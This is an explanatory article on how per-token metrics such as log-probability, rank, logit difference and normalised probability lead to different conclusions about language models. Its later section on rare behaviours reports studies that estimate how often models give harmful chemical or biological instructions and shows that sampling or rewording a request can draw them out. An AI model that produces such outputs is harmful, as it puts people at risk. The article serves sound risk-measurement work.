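# How the choice of per-token metric changes conclusions about language models

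## From logits to a score: the metrics defined

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and predicts text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In real models, this list has tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step the network outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary, and a per-token metric is a rule for reducing that output to a single number that measures how good the prediction was. One metric uses the probability of the right token, another uses its rank among the candidates, and another uses only whether it scored higher than one particular wrong token. These metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same model, so their exact definitions matter.

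### How a model predicts one token

For every token v in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score z(v), the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

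Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, work with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is Paris, and pair it with a prompt about the Colosseum, whose answer is Rome. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of just four tokens and produces these logits for the Eiffel Tower prompt:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability | Rank |
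|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 54.60 | 0.644 | −0.44 | 1 |
| Paris | 3 | 20.09 | 0.237 | −1.44 | 2 |
| a | 2 | 7.39 | 0.087 | −2.44 | 3 |
| Rome | 1 | 2.72 | 0.032 | −3.44 | 4 |
| Sum | | 84.79 | 1.000 | | |

"Paris" comes second, behind "the". But "the" can also begin a correct continuation, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in the centre of Paris", so this ranking doesn't show that the model has the location wrong. The metrics below differ largely in how they treat that "the".

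Adding the same constant to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction. A single logit therefore has no meaning on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the bare logit a somewhat unprincipled metric for this reason, though they find that it tends to work in practice. Text-generation software often divides all the logits by a "temperature" before applying softmax, which does change the probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the probability of Paris would be 0.276 instead of 0.237, even though the network is the same. Anyone comparing probabilities from two sources therefore needs to know that both left the logits unchanged. In *JET* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers, the formula's denominator explicitly includes the full vocabulary, with no temperature rescaling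 or filtering of unlikely tokens.

### Scores for the correct token

The simplest metric is the **probability** of the correct token c, written p(c). Here it is 0.237. Researchers usually report the average of p(c) over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items.

**Log-probability** is the natural logarithm of that number. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln p(c) = z(c) − ln Σ exp(z(u)),

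so for Paris it is 3 − 4.44 = −1.44. With the sign reversed, 1.44 is the token's loss, the quantity that training pushes down on average across a huge body of text. The logarithm responds to relative change. Halving the probability always costs 0.69, whether it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001, while on the plain probability scale the second fall is all but invisible.

**Rank** is the position of the correct token when the whole vocabulary is sorted by probability:

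rank(c) = 1 + the number of tokens v with p(v) > p(c).

Paris has rank 2. Softmax preserves order, so sorting by logit or by probability gives the same rank, and adding a constant to every logit or changing the temperature does not affect it. Heimersheim and Nanda count from 0, so a correct top guess has rank 0 in their notation and rank 1 here.

**Top-1 accuracy** gives an item 1 if the correct token has rank 1 and 0 otherwise, then averages over items. The Eiffel Tower item scores 0 because "the" has the highest probability. Top-k accuracy accepts any rank up to k, so the same item scores 1 when k = 2. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compute accuracy at k = 1, 2, 3 and 5, along with loss, rank and the reciprocal of rank (0.5 for Paris). All of these come from a single pass of the text through the network, without generating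 any text.

### Scores against listed alternatives

The remaining task-specific metrics bring in one or more wrong answers that the researcher has chosen in advance. **Logit difference** is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of one named wrong token w:

Δ = z(c) − z(w).

For Paris over Rome it is 3 − 1 = 2. The arbitrary constant that spoils a single logit drops out of the subtraction. So does the softmax denominator. Writing out both log-probabilities,

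ln p(c) − ln p(w) = [z(c) − ln Σ exp(z(u))] − [z(w) − ln Σ exp(z(u))] = z(c) − z(w),

and the table agrees: −1.44 − (−3.44) = 2. Logit difference and log-probability difference are one metric under two names, which is convenient when a system reports only log-probabilities. Put another way, the model finds Paris e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as Rome. The logits of "the" and "a" play no part in this.

**Forced-choice accuracy** gives an item 1 if the correct answer is the most probable among the listed options, whatever the rest of the vocabulary is doing:

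score = 1 if c is the option o with the highest p(o), and 0 otherwise.

When the only options are Paris and Rome, the item that top-1 accuracy marked wrong is now right. A short list also makes lucky guesses common. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tests models' self-awareness about quantization (the rounding of a network's numbers to fewer bits), using some question formats with two options and others with three. Guessing at random would score 1/2 with two options and 1/3 with three, so the paper corrects each raw accuracy for its chance level before averaging.

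**Option-normalised probability** keeps the same short list but records a degree instead of a verdict:

q(c) = p(c) / Σ p(o), where the sum runs over the listed options only.

For Paris this is 0.237 / (0.237 + 0.032) = 0.88, which no longer shows that the options together hold only 0.269 of the model's probability. For questions with answers lettered A to D, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) applies softmax to the logits of those four letters alone. This gives the same result as dividing the probabilities, because the full-vocabulary sum cancels. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable benchmark scores are, uses both the normalised and the unnormalised probability to measure a model's confidence in the letter it picked. Normalising there removes the probability the model assigns to whitespace, punctuation and words that open a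 line of reasoning. A researcher may want that, but it may also hide that the model gave the letters very little probability.

When there are only two options, the last three metrics collapse into one another. Dividing the top and bottom of q(c) by p(c) gives

q(c) = 1 / (1 + p(w)/p(c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)),

which is the logistic function of the logit difference. With Δ = 2 it returns 0.88, as before. The forced choice is right whenever Δ is positive, or equivalently whenever q(c) exceeds one half. With three or more options this no longer holds, since a logit difference involves one wrong answer and the model may prefer another.

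The **Brier score** also starts from the option-normalised probabilities. It adds up the squared error over the options:

Brier = Σ (t(o) − q(o))², where t(o) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

For the example, the score is (1 − 0.881)² + (0 − 0.119)² ≈ 0.028. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0. An even split between two options scores 0.5, and full confidence in a wrong option scores 2. Some authors count only one squared term when there are two options, which halves every score.

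*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) arranges several of these scores as a chain. Exponentiating the log-probability of the correct choice gives its probability, and normalising that over the answer options gives the option-normalised probability, from which either the Brier score or accuracy is computed. Exponentiating is reversible, but normalising discards the total probability of the options, and accuracy also discards how close the options were in probability.

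### One metric for the whole output

**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) is the odd one out, because it needs no correct answer. It compares two probability distributions P and Q over the full vocabulary:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)).

The KL divergence between two next-token distributions, KL(P‖Q), is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, so a report has to state the order. P and Q might come from two models given the same prompt, or from one model before and after an intervention. Zhang and Nanda take P from the run on the intact prompt and Q from an altered run.

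Suppose a change inside the toy model swaps the logits of "the" and "a". Paris still has probability 0.237, rank 2 and a logit difference of 2 over Rome, and every other score above is also unchanged. But the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is 1.11. Whether that counts as a real change or as noise depends on whether the choice of article matters to the researcher's question.

### Names that do not travel

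Metric names are not standard, so comparing papers requires checking their formulas. Schaeffer and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean forced-choice accuracy rather than top-1 accuracy over the vocabulary, as do Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) in *DataDecide*, a study of how to pick training data. Definitions of "margin" differ even in whether higher is better. Magnusson and colleagues define it as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely listed wrong answer, so higher is better. For Paris and Rome, this margin is 0.205. Patel and colleagues define it as the probability of the model's top token minus that of the correct token, so higher is worse, and the same example gives 0.407.

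### Narrow behaviours

The definitions so far assume that the answer is one token. Answers of several tokens require further decisions about how to combine the scores. Much research avoids this problem by studying narrow behaviours that a researcher can read off one or a few predicted tokens, such as completing a fact about the Eiffel Tower. Another popular example is indirect object identification, in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 sentences of this kind, using only names that are a single token in every model they tested.

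Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's output by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field study one-token answers partly because next-token prediction in general is so hard to explain this way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a complete symbolic algorithm for it is difficult to write down, and instead looks for groups of tokens whose prediction resembles a simpler task, such as identifying parts of speech. A one-token answer can also be measured exactly with little compute, since one pass yields the entire distribution and there is no need to sample or interpret generated text. It also allows tight comparisons, in which two prompts differ by a single name and the answer changes with it.

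According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), almost all of the mechanistic interpretability literature deals with tasks that require a single output token. Some later work looks for mechanisms that several tasks share. For example, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) traces one mechanism for tracking a target length across tasks as different as ending a tweet and formatting a table.

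A metric that compares only two possible answers can miss a model's preference for a third. In the scores that Mueller and colleagues report for the models themselves, GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, gets 92 per cent on indirect objects and zero on addition. The far larger Llama-3.1 8B gets 96 per cent on addition but only 71 per cent on indirect objects. These figures come from greedy generation, in which the model outputs the most likely token in its whole vocabulary, so Llama's lower score need not mean that it confuses Mary with John. It may have preferred some third word, as the toy model preferred "the".

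Most of these metrics need the model's logits or probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model do not always provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions in higher mathematics. It ranks the options by log-likelihood for models with public weights, but has to rely on generated text for closed models.

### What researchers use the metrics for

Some researchers study how an ability changes with scale, meaning more parameters, training data and computing power. Schaeffer and colleagues follow individual benchmark questions through five families of models to see how closely each score tracks the computing power spent on training. The dispute over emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and then appear abruptly in large ones, is also about the effect of scale.

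Others compare models with one another. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 different collections of text to find out whether small models can reveal which collection would produce the best large model. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 existing reasoning models, from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, without running the benchmarks. An engineer checking whether a compressed copy of a model still behaves like the original is also comparing models.

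The third use is finding which internal parts of a network matter for a behaviour. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one internal activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and uses a metric to measure how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Mueller and colleagues chose logit difference, but conceded in a footnote that no choice is perfect and that the metric helps to define the task. The *circuit-tracer* software (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces a prediction back through the network. By default it starts from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if those already hold 95 per cent of the probability, but a user can choose the difference between two logits instead. On the toy example, the default would include "the", Paris and "a", but not Rome.

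## How sound metrics come to disagree, and how to choose one

Suppose a second toy model reads the same Eiffel Tower prompt and gives Paris a logit of 4, Rome 3.5, "the" 2 and "a" 1. Call it model B, and the earlier one model A. Which of them did better depends on the metric:

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Paris | 0.24 | 0.56 | B |
| Log-probability of Paris | −1.44 | −0.58 | B |
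| Rank of Paris | 2 | 1 | B |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 | B |
| Logit difference, Paris over Rome | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Option-normalised probability | 0.88 | 0.62 | A |
| Brier score | 0.03 | 0.29 | A |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 1 | 1 | tie |

Nothing is wrong with any of these numbers. Model B is much readier to name a city at this point in the sentence, but less sure which city. The log-probability splits exactly along this line. If S is the total probability of the two cities, then p(c) = S × q(c), and so

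ln p(c) = ln S + ln q(c).

For model A this is −1.31 − 0.13 = −1.44, and for model B it is −0.11 − 0.47 = −0.58. Almost all of A's loss comes from the article "the", and most of B's comes from Rome. B is the better choice for someone who needs the next word to be Paris, but A is probably better for someone asking which model can tell the two landmarks apart.

### What leaves each metric unchanged

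Metrics disagree because some changes to the output affect one metric but not another. Four such changes account for most of the disagreements that matter in practice.

**A constant added to every logit** moves only the bare logit.

**Changing the temperature** doesn't affect metrics based only on token order, but it changes the others, and not always in the same direction. At a temperature of 2, model A's probability for Paris rises to 0.28, while model B's falls from 0.56 to 0.42. Both logit differences halve. This sensitivity is a weakness when logit difference is used to compare separate networks. Dividing all of B's logits by 0.25 would raise its logit difference from 0.5 to 2, equal to A's, without changing the order of its tokens. Part of a gap between two networks may therefore come only from how widely spread each network's logits are.

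**Raising the logits of the correct token and the named wrong token by the same amount** doesn't change their logit difference. Adding 2 to the logits of both Paris and Rome in model A raises the probability of Paris from 0.24 to 0.64 and moves it from rank 2 to rank 1, but the logit difference stays at 2. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage in the indirect-object task, because it separates the choice between Mary and John from the part of the network that determines whether a name comes next. A researcher studying that part would need a different metric.

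**Shifting probability among the other tokens** can change the rank of Paris without changing its probability of 0.24. If "the" and "a" shared their combined 0.73 equally, each would have 0.37 and Paris would drop to third place. If the same 0.73 were spread over a thousand tokens, Paris would rank first.

| Metric | Constant added to all logits | Temperature change | Equal boost to correct and named wrong token | Shift among other tokens |
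|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare logit | moves | moves | moves | same |
| Probability, log-probability | same | moves | moves | same |
| Rank, top-1 accuracy | same | same | can move | can move |
| Logit difference | same | moves | same | same |
| Option-normalised probability, Brier score (two options) | same | moves | same | same |
| Forced-choice accuracy (two options) | same | same | same | same |
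| KL divergence from the original output | same | moves | moves | moves |

Forced-choice accuracy stays the same under all four changes because it depends only on the sign of the logit difference. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish model A from model B. KL divergence is too sensitive, since nearly everything changes it.

Logit difference also doesn't distinguish a rise in the correct answer's logit from an equal fall in the wrong answer's. Lowering Rome's logit by 1 in model A raises the logit difference from 2 to 3, but it raises the probability of Paris only from 0.237 to 0.242. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

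### How averaging can reverse an order

Benchmarks average over many items, and this can make two metrics rank models differently even when they agree on the ranking for every item. Suppose one model gives the correct tokens of two items probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.4. The first model has the higher mean probability (0.45 against 0.40) but the lower mean log-probability (−3.51 against −0.92).

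The disagreement comes from the one bad item. A probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9 to the sum of logarithms, and other items can't offset it because the best possible log-probability is 0. If we sum the probabilities themselves, the same item can lower the sum by at most 1. Rank metrics can disagree in a similar way. A model with ranks of 1 and 1,000 has a far worse mean rank than one with ranks of 3 and 3, but a better mean reciprocal rank (0.50 against 0.33).

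To check whether the choice of metric could change which model scores better, a researcher can sort each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compare the two lists position by position. If one model's probability is at least as high at every position, that model scores at least as well on mean probability, mean log-probability and the mean of any other increasing function of probability. If the lists cross, as they do here (0.9 is above 0.4, but 0.001 is below it), some of these means favour one model and some favour the other, so the researcher has to decide whether rare severe failures or typical successes matter more. The check does not work for rank or logit difference, which also depend on other tokens.

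### Why equal pushes look unequal

The softmax also distorts the size of effects. The clearest way to see this is through the log-odds of the correct token, ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding 2 to the token's logit and leaving the other logits alone adds exactly 2 to its log-odds, wherever it started. The effect on probability depends heavily on the starting point:

| Log-odds | Probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
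|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.98 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

When a token's logit rises slightly, its probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Its log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − p, so log-probability rises almost one-for-one with the logit while the token is unlikely, then flattens as p approaches 1.

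Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt that asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower. The rank-based metric jumps at about layer 15, where the correct token overtakes its last competitors, and is insensitive to the other changes. At about layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference produces a jump in probability. After that layer, log-probability has little room to improve. Someone looking for "the layer where the answer appears" could name layer 15 or layer 17 from the same run, depending on the metric.

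The distortion can also make two causes appear to interact. If the log-odds start at −4 and two changes each add 2, either change alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, a gain of 0.10. Adding the second change then raises it from 0.12 to 0.50, a gain of 0.38. The changes seem to reinforce each other on the probability scale even though their effects add in log-odds. *Discourse on measurement* makes the same point about human memory, where experimental effects that add in memory strength can interact when measured as the chance of recall.

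Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a case of this in a real model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and pushed it towards the trait's answers in two ways. One was to put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The other was steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the network's internal activations. Their formula is a plain sum,

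log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. The probability of the trait's answer followed an S-curve as steering grew stronger, which corresponds to a straight line in log-odds. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

The formula is continuous, but the model's behaviour shifts abruptly around the point where the log-odds cross zero. Bigelow and colleagues could predict how many examples it would take to reach that point. The shift is real, since a user sees different answers on either side of it, but it doesn't imply that a new mechanism switched on there. The linear pattern broke down under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini.

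### Floors, ceilings and rare behaviours

Accuracy on n items changes in steps of 1/n. Very weak models get similar scores because top-1 accuracy can't fall below zero and guessing keeps forced-choice accuracy near chance. Two models that answer everything correctly also get the same score, however much their confidence differs. More test items make the steps smaller, as in the dispute over GPT-3's arithmetic, but accuracy still can't distinguish between models that answer every item correctly.

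Counting sampled outputs has the same limitation. Suppose one behaviour has a probability of one in ten thousand and another has a probability of one in a million. In 100 samples, a tester would see no case of the first 99 per cent of the time and no case of the second 99.99 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, seeing no cases rules out only probabilities above about 3 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case, the tester would need about 30,000 samples for the first behaviour and 3 million for the second. The two behaviours' log-probabilities, −9.2 and −13.8, are easy to tell apart.

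Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a reliable estimate for a one-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples. They argue that such rare events matter because ChatGPT reportedly receives 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times daily.

If the behaviour is one specified text, its log-probability can be computed without sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response shows the behaviour. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries and computed the probability that a Claude model would respond with one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, using a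 single pass per query. This gives a usable number even for a query that the model almost always refuses.

Jones and colleagues use a small test set to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find a score that high. The points should lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

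The scoring of these forecasts is also an example of a floor. The true probabilities in the worst-query tests were tiny, so both this method and a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores look nearly perfect by absolute error. It averaged below 0.02 for each method over all the tests, some of which started from as few as 100 queries. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the average errors were 1.7 for this method and 2.4 for the simpler one, or factors of about 50 and 250. Jones and colleagues report both kinds of error because absolute error is sensitive to mistakes about large probabilities and log error to mistakes about small ones.

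The method's weakness is that it scores only one fixed sentence, while a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but each query took much more compute.

Sampling depth can even change which model looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. They counted the requests that drew at least one harmful response:

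| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The fifth model, Llama-3.2-1B, went from 16.6 to 99.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy responses but end ten points apart. As the number of samples k grows, the count picks up queries with lower harm probabilities, because a query with harm probability p yields at least one harmful response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 10,000 samples, that is 63 per cent for a query with a harm probability of one in ten thousand and 1 per cent for a query with a harm probability of one in a million. "At least one in k" is therefore a soft threshold near 1/k, so two studies that use different values of k measure different things.

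Angell and colleagues estimate p itself with less computation by sampling from a copy of the model that they have steered towards harmful responses. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This takes about 500 samples for probabilities around one in ten thousand. Liu and colleagues instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift computation towards the partial responses that look most likely to end in the rare event.

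A precise estimate for one prompt may apply only to that prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests. For one request, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated harm probability from about one in a million to 0.19, a far larger change than any plausible error in the estimate.

Logarithms have their own problem at zero, where they are undefined. Log-probabilities computed directly from the logits avoid this, but sampled frequencies are often zero. When Angell and colleagues compare methods, they leave out queries with a brute-force estimate of zero and raise any estimate below one in a million to that value. This rule is reasonable, but it sets the values of the items that the log scale weights most.

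Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the choice of error measure can decide which estimation method wins. They tested methods for estimating how often a given token comes out on top over random inputs, for tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method had a lower squared error in log space than its strongest rival on all three small models they tried. The rival tends to overestimate, and it won under a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily. With true probability q and estimate p, that loss is

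q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

One loss assigns a penalty of 1.4 to a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 to a tenfold underestimate, while squared log error penalizes both equally. For a safety audit, where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, the biased method could be the right one. Neither loss is defined for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stays finite at zero and lets the user set the asymmetry.

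### Choosing a first and a second metric

Choosing a metric starts with stating the question precisely enough to show which changes in the output should count. "Does the model know where the Eiffel Tower is?" is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether the model has failed if it ranks "the" above "Paris". "Does the model prefer Paris to Rome?" does settle this, and the table of invariances then shows that logit difference is the metric to use. If a second metric is added, it should respond to some change that leaves the first one fixed. The two-option Brier score is a poor addition to logit difference because it is a function of logit difference.

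| Question | First metric | Second metric | What the second can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model's top choice be the right token? | Top-1 accuracy | Log-probability | Gains or losses that have not yet changed the top token |
| Does the model prefer one answer to another? | Logit difference | Log-probability of each answer | A shared boost, or a gain due only to the wrong answer's fall |
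| Is a weak ability improving? | Log-probability | Top-1 accuracy | Whether the gain has reached the output |
| How firmly does the model favour one listed option? | Option-normalised probability | Total probability of the options | Options that the model would hardly ever produce |
| How often will a rare behaviour occur? | Probability at the temperature used in service, compared on a log scale | Frequency among judged samples | The same behaviour in other words |
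| Did anything in the output change? | KL divergence | Logit difference | Whether the change affects the behaviour of interest |

It helps to check the baseline scores on a few dozen items before running the full experiment. If most are at zero, at chance or near 1, the metric has no room to show an effect. In patching, a low starting probability can hide components that do harm. The scores also show whether a few extreme values will dominate the mean. If they will, the sorted comparison above takes a minute and shows whether the choice of average matters.

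Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics, since the pass through the network takes most of the computation. When the metrics conflict, they trust logit difference most, because components inside a network add their contributions to the logits. That reason carries less weight when comparing separate models. For such comparisons, Patel and colleagues found no single best score. They correlated the predicted ranking of their 18 models with the actual ranking, where a correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. On benchmarks kept out of the selection, the best single score averaged 0.54, and a weighted sum of three reached 0.78.

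When the two chosen metrics disagree, the next step is to find the tokens responsible and test their effect. For models A and B, the likely cause is the probability each gives to articles. A prompt ending in "is in the city of" makes "the" or "a" unlikely as the next token. If model A then overtakes model B on probability as well, articles caused the original disagreement. If B stays ahead, its lead on the first prompt had another source, and the next thing to examine is the logits of Paris and Rome under the new prompt.

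## Scoring a whole answer: options, length, first token and generated text

"Paris" may fit in one token, but most answers don't. To score a longer answer, a researcher runs the prompt and the answer through the model together and reads off the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The answer's probability is the product of these, so its log-probability is a sum:

ln p(answer) = ln p(t₁ | prompt) + ln p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

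The sum of the token log-probabilities is exact, but only for one wording of the answer. The model splits the probability of the right location among wordings such as "Paris", "the French capital" and "the centre of Paris". An extra token nearly always lowers the sum and can never raise it, because no log-probability can exceed 0.

### Correcting for length

Suppose a model has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with either "Rome" or "the centre of Paris". "Rome" has a log-probability of −3.44. The four tokens of "the centre of Paris" have log-probabilities of −0.44, −3.00, −0.10 and −0.70.

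| Score | "Rome" | "the centre of Paris" | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −3.44 | −4.24 | Rome |
| Sum divided by tokens (1 and 4) | −3.44 | −1.06 | Paris |
| Sum divided by characters (4 and 19) | −0.86 | −0.22 | Paris |

Most of the longer answer's loss comes from "centre", which many other words could have replaced without making the city wrong. In this example, the right answer scores best only after normalisation.

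It can also do the opposite. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Mali gives Bamako a probability of 0.50 and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, 0.22. If the vocabulary splits Bamako into two tokens and Ouagadougou into five, the average log probabilities per token are −0.35 and −0.30, so the wrong city scores higher. The later tokens of "Ouagadougou" are almost certain given the first ones, which raises its average. Dividing by characters instead gives −0.12 and −0.14, which puts Bamako ahead again. Dividing by bytes gives the same result in plain English text, but a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so the two rules can differ when options mix scripts. Unlike token counts, character and byte counts don't depend on how a model splits up words.

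A different correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". If "Rome" scored −7 after that prompt and "the centre of Paris" −12, the corrected scores would be 3.56 and 7.76. This removes the advantage of phrases that are common whatever the question. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI for three benchmarks, character length for five others, and the raw sum for grammar. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often beat dividing by tokens on two common-sense benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, but dividing by tokens did better for some of its trained models.

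Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, show how much this can matter. They gave 19 models 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one correct and one not, and counted how often the correct sentence was more probable. One set tested the vocative, the form a name takes when a speaker addresses someone. Vocatives are on average 0.46 tokens longer than the ordinary forms models tend to use instead.

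| Sentences | Sum | Sum divided by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vocative, all 19 models | 0.153 | 0.323 |
| Vocative, Lapa 12B (adapted to Ukrainian) | 0.560 | 0.950 |
| Subject–verb agreement, all 19 models | 0.951 | 0.886 |

On average, the models prefer the wrong form of address under either rule, but the result for Lapa depends on which rule is used. On the same sentences, Lapa scores 0.950 for the vocative under one rule and 0.560, little better than chance, under the other. Babarytskyi and colleagues treat the 0.950 as decisive evidence against a measurement artefact, which seems too strong given the lower score.

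Dividing by tokens favors the longer sentence here. If a six-token sentence has a total log-probability of −30 and its seven-token partner has −32, the averages are −5.0 and −4.6, so the less probable sentence scores higher. In effect, the division offsets about one average token's loss for the extra token. This probably explains why accuracy on the other kinds of sentence fell.

The cleanest solution is to make the options equally long. *Anosognosia in LLMs* uses answers such as "16-bit" and matches format and token count across the choices. Most multiple-choice tests instead list the options in the prompt under letters and score the letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) treats scoring letters and scoring full answer texts as separate formulations of the task. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, training a model to give the right letter did not reliably improve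 its ranking of the answer texts.

### The first token and the generated text

With lettered options, a scorer can read the answer from the first token, which takes little compute but assumes that the model answers immediately. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit published in May 2026, includes a case where that assumption failed. It gave five small models 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, under five prompts. Four of the prompts led to ordinary scores. The fifth asked the model to think step by step and put the letter on the last line, but the scorer still took the first character of the output as the answer, so it counted outputs that began "Let…" or "First…" as wrong.

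The audit then rescored the same outputs in two ways. One searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". The other added "Final answer:" to the model's reasoning and made the model produce one of the four letters.

| Model | Mean of other prompts | First character | Text search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
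| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| Mean | 0.796 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

Changing only the evaluator moved mean accuracy by 61 points with one repair and 67 with the other. The audit states that four of the five models had fallen below the chance level of 0.25, but its figures show that all five had. A score that far below chance is a reason to read the outputs, because it can mean either a real preference for wrong answers, as with the Ukrainian vocative, or a scorer that finds no answer at all.

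Qwen ranks last under one repair, text search, and first under the other, forced letter. It sometimes repeated a letter until it hit the 256-token limit, and the search picked up one of the early repeats.

The first token causes trouble for measures of confidence too. A model is well calibrated if answers that it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

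ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. The confidence can be the raw probability of the chosen letter or its option-normalised probability. If B has a probability of 0.09 and all the letters together have 0.10, the first gives 0.09 and the second 0.90. Should such answers turn out right 90 per cent of the time, the raw version reports an error of 0.81 and the normalised version reports none.

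The audit calculated the raw and normalised errors for 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The two differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24 per cent of cases. The largest gap was for Mistral-7B judging the sentiment of film reviews, where the error was 0.891 raw and 0.066 normalised. The audit favours the normalised version for comparisons between papers, which makes most sense if the software will force the model to pick a letter.

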